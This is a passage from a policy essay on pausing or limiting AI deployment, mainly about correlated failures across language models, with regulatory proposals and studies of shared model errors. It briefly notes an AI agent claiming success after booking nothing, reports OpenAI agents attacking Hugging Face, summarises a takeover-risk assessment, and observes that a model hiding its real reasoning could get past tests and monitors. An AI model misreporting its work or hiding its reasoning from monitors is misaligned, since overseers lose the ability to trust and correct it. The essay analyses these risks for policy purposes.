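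Averages like these can hide how bad a single mistake is. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an AI system may do well on average but far worse than any human in the worst case. A travel agent whose customer wants to go to Paris might choose an inconvenient flight, but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might get lost on the airline's website, book nothing and claim to have succeeded. Supervisors know roughly what mistakes clerks make and where to look for them, but they don't yet know this about models.

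Supporters of a pause can also argue that if every clinic gave a single model's advice and every parent followed it, a mistake might last longer because there would be nothing to compare it with. Researchers could work out that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies because many babies slept in other positions, which gave them a comparison group. When people share a mistake, there is usually such a group, because some people disagree with the advice or never hear it.

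### What testing can replace

Defenders of deployment say that society can accept language models without fully understanding them, as it does some medical treatments, provided that somebody has tested them. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and nobody fully understands general anaesthesia. Patients accept both because trials and long experience have shown their effects.

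Testing can stand in for understanding if the conditions of the test resemble those of real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where they didn't. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it relied partly on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. In real use it had to predict sepsis before a doctor diagnosed it, so it didn't have that clue.

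They attribute the early Bing Chat's bizarre behaviour to a simpler oversight. Its developers apparently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Both cases can also be used to argue for iterative deployment, since real use exposed problems that the tests had missed. But patients were harmed before the sepsis tool's problems were found, whereas Bing Chat did little harm.

Testing is much worse at ruling out faults that affect every user at once. If a model reads 3,000 independently chosen letters without a serious mistake, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such letters is below about 1 in 1,000. But a fault that affects every user either occurs on a given day or doesn't, so each day counts as one observation, no matter how many letters the model reads. To be equally confident that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 days, the statistician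 needs about 3,000 days without it, or just over eight years. Developers replace their models long before then. Drug trials seldom have this problem because patients' bad reactions are usually independent, unless a batch is contaminated.

Some correlated failures are easier to test for because people can cause them on purpose. For example, a hospital can switch off its model for a day to see whether the staff cope. Understanding the models would help most with shared misjudgements that nobody has thought of, because a hospital can't rehearse those.

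### The benefits of not waiting

Every month of a pause forgoes some benefit, which is b in the break-even condition. The measured benefits are much smaller than the forecast ones. Studies that compare professionals working with and without AI generally find that it helps, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe the typical gain as modest. They also cite an estimate that AI use in August 2024 raised US labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. In a large survey that The Indian Express reported in *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), 80 percent of firms said that AI was having no impact on their productivity or employment.

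*The pause before the gale* cites a forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that AI investment would add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to growth in 2026–27. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States', one year of that extra growth would add about $125 billion to annual output, or just over $10 billion a month. This is close to the invented monthly cost in the earlier example of a six-month pause. But the bank's figure includes spending on AI investment itself, which a deployment pause wouldn't necessarily stop.

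Some AI executives predict a century's progress within a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think such forecasts leave out bottlenecks like clinical trials, which take years however fast AI finds new drugs. But they also oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. If they are right about the cars, people die when adoption is delayed. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time.

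How much society would lose from a pause depends on how adoption recovers afterwards. An advocate of a pause would say that the best time for one is now, while the measured benefits are small. If adoption quickly catches up, a six-month pause would forgo roughly six months of today's benefits. But if the pause delays the whole path of adoption by six months, society eventually loses six months of benefits at their full level, which may be many times larger. A pause restricted to new high-stakes uses would forgo much less in either case, unless those uses turn out to be the most valuable.

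### Customers who go elsewhere

A pause might also send customers to less careful suppliers. If only the leading American developers stopped releasing models, a firm could turn to a foreign competitor or download an open-weight model, which no developer would monitor for misuse or be able to withdraw.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about access in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* of May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's unforeseen dangers might justify banning some products from sale. They wrote that nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To limit access for longer, governments would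 have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and might go on to control more and more research. Narayanan and Kapoor also called this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks, whichever model the attackers use.

Some people who reject the view that AI is a normal technology still oppose slowing down. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI isn't normal, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. The US government has also refused to slow AI. In September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" it, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. While that policy lasts, an American pause would probably have to come from individual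 states or from the organisations that buy models.

The argument from displacement is strong against limits on access, since a criminal needs only one capable model, but weaker against limits on integration, which apply to the organization using the model. A rule that hospitals may not let a model decide who is treated first would bind a hospital whether its model came from OpenAI, a Chinese developer or a free download. Displacement could even make failures less correlated if customers who now share one model switched to a variety of others. But if they all moved to the same open-weight model, their failures would still be correlated, and the new model would probably be less reliable.

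In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mainly harms the country that runs it. They expect the same of accidents with non-military AI, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to compete in careless adoption. This is less reassuring if one developer serves many countries, since a bad update could then reach all of them. The Mint article also argued that the race with China was manageable, because Chinese models had stayed a few months behind American ones, probably nobody could gain a permanent lead, and China might see some merit in slowing down if the United States did.

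### Waiting for warning signs

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that strong measures should wait until there are signs of danger. His paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) considered the most extreme risk, that models might take control of the world and kill everyone. He multiplied the probability that AI systems could take over by the probability that catastrophe would follow if they could. For the first, he looked at six abilities: improving their own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. The second depended on whether the systems' goals were dangerous.

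Models in July 2024 showed some of each ability but fell well short of what a takeover might need. Planning was their greatest weakness. GPT-4, for example, had struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. People used models as tools for hacking and research, but the models did neither on their own. Baum concluded that the chance that current models were capable of takeover was low, perhaps very low, and that aggressive measures might be unwarranted until that changed. Meanwhile, governments should watch for changes and be ready to act.

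Baum's description of hacking no longer holds after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which also required planning over many steps. The evidence on research is mixed. OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to solve 377 open questions in mathematics, according to Mint. But Kapoor and colleagues reported in November 2026 that expert reviewers had rejected the AI research papers that leading agents produced in their tests. Baum had written that he would worry much more if existing models were doing most of the leading work on new ones. None of this shows that a takeover is likely, but his low estimate rested on a description that is now out of date. A supporter of a pause could accept his rule and argue that some of the signs have appeared.

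More seriously, the rule may not catch the kind of failure that Leike and Christiano feared. Baum himself included a version of Christiano's gradual scenario, in which automation at first goes well and brings "windfall profits". Anyone who waited for his six abilities to become alarming could miss it, because its early stages would look like successful deployment. To get a warning, a government would have to measure dependence as well as ability, for example by counting the hospitals that could no longer work without a model.

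## The case for limits short of a general pause

A government worried about correlated failures can limit deployment without pausing it. It can require every new model to be tested before release and keep the power to block any that fail. Or it can let models onto the market and require the organisations that use them to prepare for failure, for instance by installing updates in stages and keeping staff who can do the work by hand. Advocates of these narrower limits hope to get most of the protection of a pause while giving up far less of the benefit of using the models.

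### Release on conditions

Suppose developers are about to release 100 models, 5 of which have a dangerous fault, and a test catches four fifths of the dangerous models but wrongly fails a tenth of the safe ones. A regulator who blocks every model that fails would hold back about 14, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. A general pause would hold back all 100. The test also gives developers a reason to repair their models, because they can release the ones that pass, whereas a general pause delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

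Staged access is a milder condition. A model that could help criminals break into computers might go first to the people who defend those computers, so they can fix their software before anyone else gets the model. This makes sense as a guard against misuse, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes, because trustworthy users who rely on the same model will still share its faults.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the most detailed recent proposals for conditional release. Amodei compared the most capable models to aircraft, which have to pass technical inspections. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse a release. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other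 three. He wanted it narrow partly to prevent political favouritism. Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

By 12 September Amodei was more worried, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked developers to slow the improvement of their models, though not to halt training. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He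 wanted governments to make the first proposal compulsory, but none of the three would give public authorities the power to block a model.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column in Hot Air, is hostile to him but summarises the principles in detail. Under these principles, a government could block a model's commercial release, its training, and its use inside the developer. An agency would set capability thresholds, each with safety requirements, and could stop any model that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. These powers go well beyond those he proposed in June, and they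 cover internal use, which a halt to public releases would not.

Amodei still called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that the first argument seems to apply only to a pause that excludes China, and asked whether Amodei would favour one that included everyone. He also found no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build AI safely.

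On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a much shorter statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman named no public body to judge the safeguards and proposed no power to stop a developer. In a post reported by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

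The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The power is weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

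### Which risks the conditions cover

None of these schemes tests whether many users' failures would coincide. Under Amodei's June proposal, a regulator who found that every large bank was using the same model to assess loans couldn't block the model on that ground, because shared misjudgements about loans are not among the four risks. The tests in his November proposal, according to Hot Air, would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security. A lawyer might argue that a collapse of the payment system is a risk to national security, but the five principles include no measure of how many organisations depend on a model, or of how often its mistakes coincide with those of other models.

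When Altman and Brockman mentioned concentration, they meant concentration of power, which they expect competition to prevent. They want to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as unsure of the next word as somebody choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Because perplexity is an average for one model, it can't show whether two models with the same perplexity make the same mistakes.

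The European rules come closest to such a limit. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk takes account of a model's reach and of harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which could describe a fault that one model passes on to thousands of firms. One criterion for giving a developer extra duties is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. But this criterion doesn't limit how many firms may depend on one model. The code of practice written to help developers comply singles out four other dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

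Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. They thought existing rules might not go far enough. In their view, current AI policies, including the AI Act, understandably focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability.

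Testing for correlated failure before release wouldn't be enough, because nobody depends on the model yet. Dependence grows afterwards, one customer at a time, and no single customer's decision looks dangerous. A regulator would need a condition that takes effect later. For example, once a third of a country's hospitals used the same model to decide who is treated first, any other hospital adopting it might have to prove that it had a working fallback.

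Some also doubt that conditional release would work well against the risks it does cover. thezvi pointed out that leading developers already test their models and use outside testers, and doubted that such tests have "teeth". He also thought a developer could game its own risk reports. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the November plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control".

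Hot Air objected that Amodei's plan would bind only American developers while Chinese models were close behind, and that the outside evaluators would have ties to Anthropic. The worry about independence is reasonable, since an evaluator who depends on a developer for money or future work may hesitate to fail its model. The plan allows governments to employ the evaluators instead.

### Keeping failures apart

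Other proposals accept that firms will use models and try to prevent correlated failures. Financial supervisors have a practical reason to prefer this approach. AI itself lies outside financial regulation, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, so a supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model but can't license the model itself.

They list eleven features of AI that can worsen a financial crisis, in order of importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers and the widespread use of similar models. Their remedies include changes to bank capital requirements, stronger circuit breakers, labels on financial products that use AI, and better-staffed supervisors. They also want AI providers and users to bear some of the risk. They warn regulators against overreacting and say all the proposals need further analysis.

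Capital rules could address a problem that no bank will solve by itself. A bank whose model fails pays for its own losses, but not for the extra harm it does by failing on the same day as its rivals. So it will choose the best model available even if everyone else already uses it. A supervisor could, for instance, make banks hold more capital if they rely on the most widely used model. *Generative AI Governance*, by Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, cites a similar theoretical result about hiring, in which competing firms all adopt a more accurate algorithm and society is worse off than before.

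Supplier diversity is the most obvious remedy. Suppose a firm's model is down on 1 percent of days, and the firm keeps a contract with a second supplier whose model is just as reliable. If the two fail independently, the firm has no working model on one day in 10,000. If the correlation between the failures is 0.3, it has none on about one day in 330 (the probability is 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99). The second contract therefore cuts the number of days without a working model by a factor of 100 in the first case and about 3 in the second. The second supplier also needs spare capacity, because its model may go down too if half the economy switches to it on the same morning.

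This remedy works only if real models fail independently enough, which is an empirical question. Firms can easily overestimate how diverse their suppliers are, because two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. Adapting that model to each firm doesn't necessarily help. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether it does, using records from eight American firms that received 1.17 million job applications between 2014 and 2018. They looked at about 25,000 people who applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms. They then trained a separate copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model, on each firm's hiring decisions and used the copies to predict who would be called back.

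The eight adapted models wrongly rejected the same people significantly more often than chance would predict, although each had learned from a different firm's decisions. Simpler statistical models predicted callbacks about as well without this pattern. LLaMA-2 without any adaptation was almost useless at the task and its errors were uncorrelated, so the correlation appeared only once the model had become useful. The findings are preliminary and come from small, old models. An "error" here means only that a model's prediction differed from the decision of the firm's recruiters, who may have been wrong.

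Insurers have begun to worry about correlated failures too. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in November 2026, distinguishes concentration, where many firms depend on one supplier, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they rest on similar data or designs. Using several suppliers may therefore give a false sense of security, as Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. The study rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is evidence of what people in the insurance business fear, not of how often models fail together. But insurers have good reason to consider the question, since they can pool risks cheaply only if their customers' losses are mostly independent.

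According to Леви's article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, the study recommends that firms find out which models their suppliers' products use and settle which decisions a system may make alone. They should also check whether they can reverse its decisions, replace it, or switch it off without stopping essential work. The researchers advise against relying on compensation alone, because the losses could exceed what the insurance market can cover. Losses that large would also limit what the courts can do, although Amodei is right that developers should remain liable for carelessness even when they follow new safety rules.

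Regulators could cap the share of a critical service that one model may handle. In the earlier example of the thousand firms, dividing the customers among five developers cut the average loss from shared faults by about three quarters. But a cap forces some customers to use a worse model. If the best model makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of cases and the alternatives average 2 percent, a cap of one fifth raises the overall rate from 1 to 1.8 percent. Patients or borrowers would face these extra mistakes every day in exchange for protection from rare shared failures.

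Staggering updates reduces the loss from a bad one. In the same example, 10,500 firm-days were lost when a bad update reached all 1,000 firms at once. Suppose the developer instead sends the update to a few firms at a time and halts when something breaks. If the update has reached 200 firms by then, repairs take four days and the loss is 500 firm-days, less than a twentieth as much.

Staggering updates works only if a fault appears before every firm has the update, so it doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a particular date or a market crash. It also conflicts with urgent security repairs, since attackers can exploit the old version at firms that are still waiting. AI may make this conflict worse. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) reported that AI is speeding up the discovery of software weaknesses, which pushes organisations to update the same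 systems at the same time.

Some shared faults may never cause a dramatic breakdown. The models keep working but give bad answers, and a pattern appears only later, when otherwise unconnected firms receive similar complaints, claims and lawsuits. Teleborsa describes this as one way correlation may be discovered. No firm can see such a pattern in its own records, so somebody has to monitor the whole population of models. A regulator could send the same few thousand test cases to every widely used model each month and record which cases several of them get wrong. This would reveal shared mistakes on the kinds of cases in the test, but not on kinds the test leaves out.

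### Safeguards that fail together

The layered defences that developers such as OpenAI rely on, known as defence in depth, can also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how far the main AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, if ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is only one in ten billion.

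Even slight dependence destroys most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose the ten techniques are independent except in one situation, which has a 1 percent chance of arising and defeats them all. The chance of total failure is then at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times higher than if they were fully independent. Adding more techniques with the same weakness can't reduce it below 1 percent.

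Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable product. Another is a sudden jump in AI abilities, which may take AI beyond the range in which a technique works. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once, although the techniques differ notably. Their analysis was theoretical, and they describe the question as inherently uncertain.

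They concluded that developers should deploy potentially catastrophic systems more cautiously if the techniques would mostly fail together, and that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently to one that fails less. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails equally often, and always on the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the first, cuts the risk to 3 percent.

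Their study left out safety tests and monitoring, which they regard as promising additions because they work differently. But the safeguards used in conditional release could also fail together. If a test before release, an embedded evaluator and a monitoring program all depend on reading a model's written reasoning, a model that hides its real reasoning could get past all three. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

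### The person who checks the machine

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer as their safeguard. The reviewer approves the model's recommendations and takes over if the model is wrong or unavailable. This works only if the reviewer would notice a mistake and could do the job alone, and both become less likely as the model gets better.

If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checks 200 cases a day will see about one mistake per working week. If she approves everything without reading it, she will still be right 99.9 percent of the time, and her supervisor will probably praise her speed. Deferring to the model like this is often called automation bias. It isn't always laziness, since someone with little time has good reason to trust a usually reliable adviser, but the habit leaves her unprepared for the case where the model is wrong.

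Experts also defer to AI, and wrong suggestions often mislead them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 percent to 46 percent.

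If a model is wrong in 1 percent of a million decisions, a reviewer who catches 95 percent of its mistakes would let 500 through, while one who catches only 20 percent would let 8,000 through. Deferring to the model also makes mistakes more correlated. Reviewers at a thousand firms may have different training and opinions, but if they all follow the same model, they will approve the same mistakes. Cecchetti and colleagues add that good results in normal times can lead people to trust AI too much, and that people who have seen it do well at one task may trust it with others it can't handle.

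Reviewers may also be a poor fallback during an outage. Someone who approves 200 of a model's decisions a day may be able to decide only 20 cases a day without it. Their office could then handle only a tenth of its usual work, and less if the reviewers have lost practice.

Organisations can make review more useful by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, or by planting known mistakes among the cases to see whether she catches them. They can also have staff decide a random 5% of cases without the model, which keeps people in practice and provides a comparison that may reveal the model's mistakes. But in an office that handles 2,000 cases a day, deciding 100 of them by hand would take five people on top of the ten reviewers. A firm that has bought a model to save on staff will be tempted to skip this, so a rule that merely requires "human oversight" may achieve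 little.

### Many small uses

Some people accept everything Leike said about ignorance and still see no reason for a general limit. If nobody understands how a model works, nobody should let it run a nuclear reactor or decide who gets a liver transplant. But that doesn't seem to be a reason to stop it from suggesting recipes or drafting letters, where mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. On this view, ignorance justifies only keeping models out of high-stakes uses. Such a rule would be simple and would keep most of today's benefits.

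An advocate of wider limits can reply that the losses from many small uses add up, but the total can still fall far short of a catastrophe. Suppose that 50 million office workers each lose an hour to an outage, and that an hour's work is worth $40. The loss is $2 billion, which is a lot for a single outage but less than 2 percent of what a $30 trillion economy produces in a working day.

The reply is much stronger where small decisions affect something that people share. Suppose a million customers of one bank ask their assistants about a rumour, and the assistants, which all run on the same model, advise each customer to move $5,000 elsewhere to be safe. Each transfer is minor and easy to reverse, but together they take $5 billion out of the bank in an afternoon, and the bank may fail. Hiring has a similar problem. A wrong rejection does little harm to one firm, but an applicant whom every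 firm rejects for the same mistaken reason may be out of work for a long time.

A list of high-stakes uses should also include uses that are harmless one at a time but dangerous when many people act on the same advice. Most recipes and letters would still be exempt. But neither a bank nor its customers can see that a million people are getting the same answer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to, and a regulator could require it to report such surges. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody would be able to notice.

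## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several suppliers, capping one model's share of a service and having one model check another all depend on different models failing on different occasions. If the models mostly make the same mistakes, an economy that uses ten of them may be little safer than one that uses a single model. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving many models the same exam questions and comparing their wrong answers.

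### How to count shared mistakes

How often two models give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they are, so it is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. Even if their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81 percent of the questions, so they will agree at least that often. Two models that are each right half the time will both be right on only 25 percent.

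Suppose two models take the same test of 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. Suppose instead that both are right on 72 and both wrong on 12, and that they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. They then fail together three times as often as they would by chance, and they choose the same wrong option in three quarters of those shared failures. If each picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

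The second figure matters a lot to anyone who uses one model to check another. They can tell something is wrong when the models disagree, even if both answers are wrong, but they get no warning when both models give the same wrong answer.

One measure, called error consistency, looks only at whether the models are right or wrong on the same questions:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

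In the example, both models are right or both are wrong on 84 percent of questions, and chance predicts 68 percent, so the result is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this equals r, the correlation that sets the correlation floor. The measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore devised CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the same formula but counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability each model gave each option. If only the final answers are known, CAPA in the example is about 0.45. A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

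*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. Among the questions that both models got wrong, it calculates the share on which they chose the same wrong option, which is 0.75 in the example. This measure doesn't include how often both models get the same question wrong.

### Rival models and the same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covers mainly open-weight models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its questions have four options. The researchers also asked 20 models to score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and checked whether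 the models' scores differed from these ratings in the same direction.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or combinations | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% | – |
| The same, by chance | 13% | 33% | – |
| Effect of a shared company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
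| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM, chose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. For the résumés, the table gives effects on the correlation between two models' departures from the human ratings. That correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair. It probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because any error in a human rating counts as a mistake by both models. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' scores, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

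On HELM, whether two models came from different companies made surprisingly little difference to how often they shared mistakes, and accuracy mattered much more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both were wrong. A firm that wants a second supplier will naturally look among the best models, whose wrong answers are most alike.

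On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A customer who bought both to guard against errors would have gained almost nothing.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that similarities between models from the same developer wouldn't distort the result. On two large sets of exam questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different type of network might not be enough to avoid it.

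Goel and colleagues worried about this because people increasingly use models to grade other models. They had nine models mark answers from 39 others without seeing the correct ones. They found that all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for how accurate the marked models were. For instance, a larger model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a much larger Llama model 67 percent, although the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

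### Twenty firms and one applicant

Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use models to rank applicants for the same job, to see how shared mistakes might affect job seekers. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms and independent rankings, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people.

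Using different models clearly helped, but much less than it would have if the firms' decisions had been independent. Applicants who applied to 20 firms had a 20 percent risk of getting no interview, the same as with five or six independent chances. The share of applicants with no interview was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when each used one of the latest models.

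The comparison with 0.3 percent may make the models look worse than they are. Some résumés are a poor fit for the job, as Kim and colleagues point out, and 20 careful human recruiters would reject many of the same people. The simulation also used only 60 résumés. It shows that an applicant rejected by one model doesn't get an independent chance with another, but we can't tell from it how much worse off applicants are than they were with human recruiters.

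In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, so half of them found a job whichever models the firms used. The applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because those the model favoured received several offers and could choose between them. Among the arrangements that used models, the firms did worst when they all shared one and best when each used one of the latest models, even though the latest models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models. When all the firms used the same model, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times if the firms chose at random.

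If the number of jobs is fixed, shared mistakes don't necessarily leave more people out of work, but they make it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' results.

### Similar wording and shared mistakes

Models also resemble one another when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They asked each model for 50 answers to each request, then measured how similar the answers were using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both began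 a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Critics have disputed how much this means. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between randomly paired answers, 10 to 20 percent, as a baseline, but most of those pairs answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common, as two recipes for onion soup do. Some excess similarity remained when they used a stricter comparison. They also disputed that the metaphors fell into two groups and found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, but they left open whether the hivemind is real.

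Models can use similar wording without making the same mistakes. If many chatbots compare time to a river, for example, nobody is harmed. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write alike also fail alike in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 answers to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests from 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6. They then gave the same models ten sets of exam questions, with five attempts at each question.

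They measured how differently two models write with a compression program, which shortens a text by finding patterns that repeat. If two texts share many patterns, a file containing both is not much longer than a file containing one:

distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If they share no patterns, they compress to 220 bytes together and the distance is 1. Two texts can also look different just because they use different characters, so Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions didn't explain.

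Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure made the same mistakes less often. After Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.22, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative for all ten sets of questions, though the interval excluded zero for only four. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in rank. It also depends on the scrambling step, because the correlation was slightly positive for the unadjusted distance.

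On a scale where zero is chance, shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. A firm that chose two models because they write differently might avoid about half of the shared mistakes beyond chance, although Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way works. The hivemind study by Jiang and colleagues measured similarity of meaning, which had no clear relationship with shared mistakes when Tieman and Markou controlled only for ability. The study is therefore poor evidence for correlated failure, whether or not its critics are right.

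### Questions that are hard for every model

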